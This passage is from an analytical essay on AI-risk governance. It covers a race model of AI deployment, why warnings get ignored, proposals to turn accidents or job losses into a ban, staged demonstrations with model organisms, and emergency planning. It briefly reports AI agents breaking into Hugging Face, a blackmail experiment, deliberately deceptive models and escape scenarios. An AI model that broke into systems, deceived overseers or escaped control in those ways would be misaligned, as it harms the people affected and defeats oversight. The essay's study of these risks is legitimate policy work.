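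Voters also give politicians a reason to wait. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, 2009) compared presidential election results with federal spending on disasters. It found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, though it estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. The politician who spends that dollar may have left office by the time anyone benefits, and people whose houses didn't flood may never know who was responsible.

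The estimate of $15 is an average, so the return would probably fall if governments spent much more. The US government also spent comparatively little on preparedness, which makes any effect on votes harder to detect. Voters may be acting sensibly, because they can see whether relief arrives but can't easily tell useful preparation from waste. Even so, their behaviour gives officials little incentive to prepare.

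### A race in which the danger cancels out

Everyone might understand the warning, remember it, and want to stop, yet still go on because of competition. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two players to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and takes a prize worth *V* if the system is safe, which has probability *p*. If the system isn't safe, both players suffer a loss *D*. When the winner takes the whole prize,

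leader's payoff = pV − (1 − p)D − I

follower's payoff = −(1 − p)D.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − p)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels out when the player compares the two. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. The advantage of leading is then just pV − I.

Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion, deployment costs $10 billion, and the system has a 90% chance of being safe. If a disaster would cost each company $1,000 billion, the leader expects to lose $20 billion and the follower $100 billion. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather lead than follow. Now suppose a warning convinces both that a disaster would cost twice as much. Each expects to lose $100 billion more, but the advantage of leading is still $80 billion.

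| Situation ($ billions) | Cost of disaster to each | Leader | Follower | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 90% safe | 1,000 | −20 | −100 | 80 |
| Both 90% safe | 2,000 | −120 | −200 | 80 |
| Self 90% safe, rival 80% | 1,000 | −20 | −200 | 180 |
| Self 90% safe, rival 80% | 2,000 | −120 | −400 | 280 |
| Both 90% safe, leader liable for 800 | 1,000 | −100 | −100 | 0 |

Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes large enough to make leading better than following but too small to make deployment worthwhile in itself. In the first row of the table, the region runs from about $11 billion to $122 billion. Doubling the cost of disaster raises the upper end to about $233 billion, so the players race at an expected loss over a wider range of prizes.

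A warning could even speed up the race if each company thinks it is more careful than its rival. In the third and fourth rows of the table, a company believes that its own system is 90% safe and its rival's is 80% safe. It therefore expects a greater risk of disaster if the rival finishes first, so the worse the disaster would be, the more it wants to finish first itself. Both companies can believe they are the more careful one, though at most one can be right. Anthropic made a related argument when it said the hacking ability of models like Mythos was a reason for the United States and its allies to keep their lead.

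Liability changes the result because only the leader pays it. If the leader would owe a further $800 billion after a disaster, a 10% chance of paying takes $80 billion off its expected payoff, which cancels the advantage of leading. Tan's general rule sets a higher liability, twice what each player would lose, so that the leader waits as long as an official who counted both sides' losses would. Here that is $2 trillion, which no company could pay and nobody could collect if the world ended. Tan therefore recommends that companies deposit money before deployment, and thinks liability would work best against disasters that people survive.

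The deposit may not need to be so large. Under Tan's proposal, a company forfeits the money if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows, but in the equations it loses the money only if the system turns out to be unsafe. A guaranteed loss of $80 billion would cancel the advantage in this example just as well as a 10% chance of losing $800 billion. The proposal would still require someone to certify that such a system is safe, which nobody can do reliably yet.

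### How far to trust the race model

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes the whole prize. If the follower gets a share *s*, the advantage of leading falls to (1 − 2s)pV − I. A 30% share reduces it from $80 billion to $26 billion. For this reason, Tan suggests profit-sharing agreements, though in this example the follower's share would have to be about 48% to meet the same strict standard as the $2,000 billion liability.

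So far, the AI industry does not look like a race with a single winner. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the original Mythos on a simulated attack within weeks, and several companies sell models of similar ability. Tan would answer that this describes today's products, and that a self-improving system could give its owner a decisive lead. That is possible, but the assumption that the follower gets nothing is based on a forecast rather than observation.

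Human extinction would harm everyone equally, but smaller disasters would not. A company that causes one can expect lawsuits, lost customers and angry regulators, while its rival may gain customers. These extra losses work like liability and discourage the leader from taking risks. The cancellation effect is therefore weakest for survivable disasters, which are the only ones that can serve as warnings.

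A warning may also change people's estimate of how likely a disaster is, whereas Tan's discussion of warning shots is mainly about how bad it would be. If both companies decide that their systems are only 50% safe, the advantage of leading falls from $80 billion to $40 billion, because the prize is less likely to arrive. They would still race in this example, but not if the prize were less than $20 billion.

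The most important assumption is that the rival will deploy anyway. Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the prospect of a worse war deters it more. Most real situations probably lie between the two. Suppose that if a company waits, its rival deploys with probability *q*, and otherwise nobody deploys or loses anything. With the figures in the first row of the table, leading costs $20 billion and waiting costs *q* × $100 billion, so the company should lead only if it thinks *q* is above 20%. If a warning doubles the cost of disaster, leading costs $120 billion and waiting costs *q* × $200 billion, so the threshold rises to 60%.

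In this version a warning helps, and a worse danger helps more, unless the company is nearly certain that its rival will go ahead. Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, reached a compatible result with an earlier model, in which mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, and that by now each side can assume that the other is accelerating. Better monitoring of rivals could partly settle this factual disagreement. Tan agrees that monitoring would help early on but warns that it could provoke a final sprint when the slower side learns that it is about to lose.

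The model has no data behind it, and companies have sometimes held back. Anthropic restricted Mythos, and OpenAI delayed some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Both companies expected to resume, so these pauses are only modest evidence against the model. But they show that companies in a race can respond to a warning even when doing so puts them at some disadvantage.

### What works against each kind of warning

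The near-miss effect is strongest for demonstrations. If nobody gets hurt, people can easily conclude that the safeguards worked, especially when a laboratory contained the danger. The bird flu experiments led to a funding pause only after unrelated accidents with familiar germs. Mythos was taken more seriously, perhaps because it found flaws in software already in use, so the software's users could see that something had almost failed. Demonstrations also leave no victims for politicians to help, which matters if voters reward politicians for providing relief.

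Disasters get attention easily, but people soon forget them, and voters prefer relief to preparation. After COVID-19, Congress paid for relief but not for the White House's plans to prepare for the next pandemic. A disaster also leaves little time to write a good law, so the result may depend on who already has a draft. Competition is likely to be a bigger obstacle to regulating AI than it was to regulating thalidomide, because the FDA could stop every company from selling the drug in the United States at once, and no agency can yet stop all the world's AI developers at once.

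The main problem with job losses is that they may never produce a focusing event. They fit Downs's conditions well, since a minority suffers while most people get cheaper goods. People can also come to see each year's slightly weaker hiring as normal and judge the next year against it, much as NASA's engineers did with damage to the rings. Riots have sometimes served as focusing events, but they often drew attention to the unrest rather than the lost jobs. Competition works differently here than in Tan's model. An employer who automates doesn't share the loss with the workers it lets go, so there is no common danger for competition to cancel out.

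### Warnings that leave no trace

Most of this evidence comes from disasters, which makes societies look worse at heeding warnings than they are. After an accident, investigators search for warning signs that people ignored and nearly always find some, but nobody searches as hard through the files of a plant where nothing went wrong. We can't tell how much the ignored memo about the Davis-Besse reactor should have worried its readers without knowing how many equally alarming memos were not followed by an accident.

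Suppose experts give a government 1,000 warnings, of which 100 are about real dangers. The government acts on 80 of the real ones, preventing those disasters, and on 200 of the 900 false alarms. The other 20 real dangers turn into disasters, and inquiries find that officials ignored a warning every time. A historian who studied only those 20 disasters would conclude that governments never listen, although this one acted on 80% of the warnings about real dangers. It was also right to ignore 700 of the 720 warnings it ignored, or 97%, but few people write about false alarms that were ignored.

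The warnings it acted on are confusing too. Nothing bad happened in any of the 280 cases, so it may be impossible to tell the 80 successes from the 200 wasted efforts. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the millennium bug, a fault that would have made some computers misread the year 2000, and very little broke. Many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax, while many programmers believed they had prevented a disaster. Countries that had done much less, such as Italy, also had few problems, which suggests that at least some of the spending was unnecessary.

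Acting on a false alarm can do harm. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread, and the vaccine caused a rare paralysing illness in a few hundred of them. Officials who remember that campaign have a reason to hesitate over the next warning, and if that warning proves correct, people will say they ignored it.

Research that starts from every event of a certain kind avoids much of this problem. Gallagher counted all the major floods, and the airline study included near misses that never led to a crash. Both still found that people responded too briefly or too selectively, so the pattern isn't just a product of hindsight. These studies can't establish what share of serious warnings societies ignore overall, and nobody seems to have a good estimate.

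Picking cases by their outcome can also hide a real danger. The night before the *Challenger* launch, with below-freezing temperatures forecast for the morning, engineers and managers discussed whether cold harmed the O-rings. They looked only at earlier flights with ring damage. Damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The inquiry later added the flights without damage and found that all four flights below 65°F had damaged rings, compared with 3 of the 19 warmer ones.

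## Whether to wait for warnings, stage them or use them

People so often ignore warnings that anyone who wants to restrain AI has to decide how much to rely on them. Some philosophers think campaigners should be ready to use an accident to push for a ban, and others expect more from anger over lost jobs. Researchers at MIRI have asked how to stage a convincing warning safely, although MIRI thinks the existing evidence justifies a halt. Other experts would rather use ordinary regulation to deal with problems as they appear.

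### Turning accidents into a ban

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive AI. Scientists may never manage to build extremely powerful systems, or humanity may ban the research. If such systems are built, they may not have the goal of destroying us (alignment), or people may reliably detect and disable the ones that do (oversight).

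1. A lasting ban is one of the few ways to survive.
2. A ban is hard to get, because people disagree about the danger, AI is profitable, and its developers are racing one another.
3. Accidents are among the most plausible ways to overcome these obstacles. They could convince sceptics, and they could give rival governments something obvious to agree on, such as banning the ability that caused the accident.
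4. Much safety research tries to prevent accidents.
5. That research therefore has a hidden cost, because it makes a ban less likely.
6. People who think a ban matters should put more effort into making sure that an accident, if one happens, leads to a ban.

Their example begins in 2030, when a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes and AI development continues. In 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They don't conclude that people should let any particular accident happen, because one accident may barely change the chance of a ban, and preventing it spares its victims.

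An accident would have to be fairly large to produce a ban, and larger accidents are less likely. Cappelen and colleagues add that an AI system must clearly have caused the accident, and that the developer must be unable to prevent a repeat with a small change. An AI system clearly caused the Hugging Face break-in, but it probably didn't meet the second condition, since OpenAI could promise better isolation and closer monitoring.

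The historical precedents are mixed. Cappelen and colleagues say that the *Hindenburg* disaster ended airship technology and that nobody has built an American nuclear plant from scratch since Three Mile Island. But reactor orders had collapsed years before that accident. Cappelen and colleagues also acknowledge that governments have banned neither cars nor polluting machines, even though air pollution kills about 7 million people a year and cars kill over a million.

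They estimate the risk of destruction by multiplying the chances that each of the four protections fails. One of their imaginary readers has most faith in a ban, and another in alignment. Suppose safety research makes oversight ten percentage points more likely to work but, by preventing accidents, makes a ban ten percentage points less likely.

| Reader | Chance of a ban | Chance oversight works | Humanity destroyed |
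|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts a ban, before | 30% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Trusts a ban, after | 20% | 20% | 48.6% |
| Trusts alignment, before | 20% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Trusts alignment, after | 10% | 50% | 20.3% |

The research does slight harm on the first reader's figures and slight good on the second's. If it lowers a ban's chance of success by ten points and raises oversight's by ten, it does harm only if the ban's chance was more than ten points higher to begin with. These ten-point changes are invented, and they favour the argument that the research does harm, because preventing one accident would probably change the chance of a lasting ban by much less. An accident could also make a ban less likely by increasing demand for AI as a defence.

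### Whether this means allowing accidents

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to significantly raise the chance of serious accidents for a ban that may never come and may not be needed. In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they propose neither causing nor allowing accidents. In their view, you allow an accident in the morally relevant sense if people would ordinarily expect you to help and you know you could have prevented it.

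That defence works for a campaigner who responds to an accident she could not have stopped, but less well for Cappelen and colleagues' advice on regulation. Under licensing, a developer needs approval before releasing a model, whereas under liability it can release the model but must pay for any harm. They suggest that people who want to make use of accidents may have reason to prefer liability, because it is less likely to prevent them. The public does expect regulators to prevent accidents, so choosing a rule partly because it is less likely to do so looks a lot like allowing them. A better argument for liability is that it can discourage racing, as in Tan's model.

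Sterri and Skjelbred also have practical objections. Companies that profit from AI could describe a small accident as a glitch they can fix, while a nearly existential one might come too late for anyone to control the technology. Their biggest worry is that no serious warning will come, because a dangerous system might behave well until it is strong enough to win. The incidents of 2026 weaken this objection a little, since agents did misbehave while people could still stop them, but they don't show that more capable systems will also misbehave early enough to be stopped.

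### Using anger over lost jobs

Sterri and Skjelbred think job losses would work better as warnings than accidents would. Mass unemployment would be hard to dismiss as a glitch, and it would matter to people who take no interest in AI safety. They expect trade unions to lead the opposition, perhaps joined by small businesses and employers' organisations that rapid automation would also hurt. Workers in many countries could then demand an enforceable ban on frontier research. Such a ban would protect people from existential risk as a side effect of protecting their jobs.

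They think this would work only if automation came as a fast shock. If it came slowly, new jobs would replace some of the old ones, and governments could calm people with small concessions. Workers who lost their jobs one at a time might also blame themselves for not learning new skills. So far, AI seems to be affecting employment slowly, mainly through weaker hiring of young people.

Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that, in the short run, people who want a ban might have to support faster automation and oppose labour protections, taxes on AI and a universal basic income, since measures that reduce the harm to workers could prevent them from mobilising. They admit that this is ethically dubious, but consider it less bad than using accidents. Most people accept that a company may replace workers with machines if it gives them proper notice, partly because automation makes nearly everyone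 richer in the long run.

The comparison seems weak. A company that automates wants cheaper production and would be just as happy if its former workers found better jobs the next day, whereas a campaigner who opposes unemployment support to make workers angry enough to revolt needs them to suffer. The plan also requires some people to speed up automation while others organise its victims, and it might fail if the victims found out. Sterri and Skjelbred leave open whether anyone could keep the plan secret, but the idea is already public because they published it in a journal.

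They also worry that rapid job losses could increase existential risk. Unemployed experts might be more willing to help someone misuse AI. Economic turmoil could bring authoritarian governments to power, which would make international agreement harder. It could also raise the risk of nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Even so, they doubt that slowing automation would be safer. If deployment were banned, investors could keep paying for research while they waited for the ban to end, and companies would then release much more capable systems all at once.

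Cappelen and colleagues reply that they know of no good example of labour unrest permanently ending automation in an industry. The closest case they find is New Jersey, where an old law inspired by worries about automation still bars drivers from pumping their own petrol. They also point out that angry workers in the United States have little influence over policy in China. Fast automation could make a ban harder to get, because AI will be harder to give up once the economy depends on it.

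The studies by Wu and by Di Tella and Rodrik suggest that people threatened by automation may turn against foreign trade instead, which supports these doubts about an international movement. A movement that blames foreigners seems unlikely to work with them on a worldwide ban. Still, neither study covered a sudden wave of job losses that everyone knew AI had caused.

### Whether the job losses would come in time

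Mass unemployment may also come too late to be a warning, because a company can finish training a dangerous model long before other companies have reorganised their work around it. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that building such models costs so much that investors will demand evidence of profits along the way. Developers would therefore have to keep selling products, which would rapidly automate work before any model could threaten humanity.

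This is a reasonable argument that useful products will come before the most dangerous models, but it doesn't show that mass unemployment will too. A developer can make money by selling assistants that help people do their existing jobs, and investors may keep funding it because they expect large profits later. Sterri and Skjelbred observe that businesses have adopted AI slowly even though current models could do much knowledge work. They use this to argue that faster automation would be safe for now, but it also suggests that models can become very capable well before many people lose their jobs.

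In 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face without any mass unemployment beforehand, and a model that OpenAI did not plan to sell was behind most of the attack. The attack did not threaten humanity's survival, so it does not refute the investor argument, but it shows that a serious loss of control can happen without mass unemployment first.

Even if the job losses came first, workers would have to organise and governments would have to agree on a ban before the danger arrived. The United States imposed broad tariffs on Chinese goods long after the China shock had levelled off. A faster shock would probably produce a faster response, but an international ban is much harder to arrange than a tariff.

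### Staging a convincing demonstration

A staged warning could avoid both the victims of a real disaster and the wait for one. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI agenda of about 400 research questions, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask how to set up controlled scenarios that would convince people without being dangerous. One suggestion is to use model organisms, which are AI models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait to study it. Barnett and Scher leave the main question open but note that evidence that convinces one official may not convince another, so it makes sense to find out first what each would take seriously.

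The response to Claude Mythos Preview suggests that officials will find a demonstration more credible if outsiders can check it and the developer gives something up. The audience also needs a remedy. After the Aurora test, for example, power companies still wanted clearer instructions.

The strength of the evidence also depends on who chooses the test. Suppose researchers adjust a scenario until a model misbehaves. They would get a dramatic result 95% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, the ratio the sceptic Ben used for a staged escape. If Ben chose the scenario himself and nobody could adjust it, the model might misbehave 20% of the time if the danger were real and 2% of the time if it were not. The ratio would then be 10, and a dramatic result would raise his estimate from 5% to about 34%.

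Even if the danger is real, Ben's test has an 80% chance of showing nothing. A fair demonstration has to be able to fail, and the risk of failure was part of Stimson's objection to demonstrating the atomic bomb. Researchers can reduce the problem by running many tests and agreeing beforehand to publish all the results. They should also report how many versions they tried, since critics of the blackmail experiment reasonably wanted to know this.

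Model organisms are especially easy to criticize as contrived, since a model trained to deceive people will of course deceive them. The experiment can still show whether a company's safety checks would catch a deceptive model, though not whether ordinary training would produce one. Officials might find it more useful to know about the checks, particularly if the company had said they would work.

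A demonstration can also spread the ability it reveals, as critics of the bird flu experiments feared, or encourage rivals to develop it, as the Franck Report warned. Showing the evidence privately reduces both risks, but secrecy can keep information from the people who need it, as it did with Aurora.

Cappelen and colleagues mention that a faked accident might lead to a ban, though they don't recommend faking one. Faking one would be a bad idea even for someone who cared only about getting the ban, because if anyone exposed the fraud, people would have good reason to distrust the next real warning.

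### What forecasters expect a warning shot to do

Estimates of how a warning shot would change existential risk can seem contradictory. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, the sceptics expected deadly AI incidents to raise their estimate from 0.1% to 0.25%. Participants who were already worried expected the same incidents to lower theirs, apparently because they thought society would respond.

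Both groups could be reasoning well, because a warning shot is evidence that the danger is real but may also lead people to reduce it. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 1% chance that the danger is real and a 10% chance that it would then destroy humanity, an overall risk of 0.1%. If the incidents raise the first figure to 5% and the response cuts the second to 5%, the overall risk rises to 0.25%. Someone who starts at 90% and 30% puts the overall risk at 27%. The incidents can't raise 90% by much. If they raise it to 99% and the response again halves the second figure, the overall risk falls to about 15%.

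All of these figures except the sceptics' two totals are invented, but they show why a rising estimate needn't mean the incidents made the world more dangerous. They also show that the worried group's optimism depends entirely on a good response. In a smaller study, experts seem not to have expected a warning shot in which AI took administrative power away from people to reduce the risk. They may have doubted that such an event would provoke the right reaction or that people could recover from it, but this is weak evidence because only four to six experts answered each question.

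### Preparing before anything happens

Some people who campaign for a pause in AI development find it callous to hope for a disaster, and they doubt that one would help much by itself. If a misaligned system killed patients in several hospitals, early reports might attribute the deaths to power cuts or faulty software. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story. These campaigners conclude that they have to explain the danger beforehand so that people can recognise it when it occurs. Others agree but would also keep some proposals in reserve, protect their credibility and build relationships with officials, because a chance to change policy can come at any time.

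If Anyone Builds It recommends acting on the evidence that already exists. MIRI fears that companies would turn even a terrible event into an argument for more AI. After an attack with an AI-designed pathogen, they might say they needed to hurry to build a better system for stopping pandemics. If the attacker had tricked a model into helping, the companies might say a more intelligent model would have noticed. MIRI also worries that readers could use its own alarm as an excuse for delay, by deciding that someone else will now deal with the problem or that a clearer alarm will come later.

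This is a good argument against waiting, but it doesn't show how to get a halt that most governments don't want. Barnett and Scher suggest an intermediate step, an "Off Switch" built before anyone agrees to use it. It would consist of the technology, laws and institutions that governments need to stop dangerous AI work around the world. It could have several levels, and a first version might cover only the United States. Someone who thinks a halt is unnecessary today could still support having the option.

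The proposal would be much harder to carry out than installing a shutdown button at one company. Governments would need to know where the specialised chips are and what people are using them for, and they would need to agree on who could order a halt. A false alarm could be very expensive, and a government might abuse its new powers. Barnett and Scher cite the treaties against biological weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals as partial precedents. They concede that most technologies restricted in this way offered modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will probably be extremely useful up to the point when it has to be stopped.

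### Emergency plans

Governments could prepare for emergencies without deciding whether to halt anything. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked how the US government would handle an AI system escaping control, the theft of a powerful model, and users bypassing a model's safeguards to make biological weapons. In their first scenario, some employees know that their company is doing something dangerous but don't know whom to tell.

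They recommended regular government interviews with developers' staff, a hotline run by people who understand AI, and inspectors based inside companies, like those at nuclear plants. They also wanted a dedicated response unit, agreed triggers for emergency plans, and regular drills. The break-in at Hugging Face two years later made the interviews and inspectors look sensible. Either might have alerted officials to the messages OpenAI's staff noticed in May, though inspectors can miss things.

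Plans can also fail because they were made for the wrong event. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, yet the country had not prepared for a virus that people could spread without symptoms. The paper proposes working out what a government must be able to do in many different crises, without trying to predict which will happen. Officials could also agree in advance which agency will act, and what it will do, if a model reaches a certain level of ability.

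To try this out, they covered four threats: loss of control, AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, and the use of AI to concentrate power. For each threat they chose scenarios that were as different as possible. For each ability a government might need, they then asked whether it could be used in time, whether it would help, and whether anything else could replace it. Mobilising institutions and acting with other countries ranked near the top under most definitions of a good plan. Containing a model already in use was needed less often but could be decisive.

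The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 abilities on their list, and the research team did the rating themselves, so the rankings are little more than an illustration. The most worrying result was that some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 abilities, with no substitutes. If each of 12 has a 90% chance of working, and they fail independently, the chance that all of them work is

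0.9^12 ≈ 28%.

Drills seem especially valuable in that case, because they can reveal a missing phone number or an unclear legal power before an emergency. They also cost much less than most restrictions on AI, and people who disagree about existential risk can support them.

### Relying on ordinary regulation

Many experts think governments can manage AI without a halt or a decisive shock. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru has questioned how seriously people should take existential worries. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make one of the best cases for gradual regulation in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly and are most cautious where mistakes are dangerous. This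 would give regulators time to learn from smaller failures. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict who can build powerful models, partly because such restrictions concentrate power.

Aviation is a good example for their side. Investigators study every crash in detail, and American regulators have kept fatal accidents below one per 20 million flight hours, as *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges. Nobody had to ban aircraft or wait for one disaster to change everyone's mind. MIRI answers, as it does for NASA, that AI developers can't yet trace a failure to its cause. Unlike a plane crash, a superintelligent system's failure might also kill most of the people who could learn from it.

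Gradual evidence can also persuade people. In an April 2024 interview that Cappelen and colleagues quote, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said "we don't have clear and present danger" and that the case for an emergency rested on a line on a graph. By September 2026 he was publicly arguing that models were outpacing safety measures, although no AI disaster had killed large numbers of people. He had more information than most people and had worried about the risk from the start, so his change of view doesn't show that a legislature would respond the same way.

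The disagreement depends largely on how quickly AI becomes dangerous and whether people would survive its first major failure. If the pace of adoption limits the danger, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, regulators can probably correct their mistakes as they go. The July break-in is some evidence against that view, because it happened during a test, before any customer had adopted the main model involved. But everyone survived it, and incident reporting and outside inspections, both ordinary kinds of regulation, could have caught it earlier.
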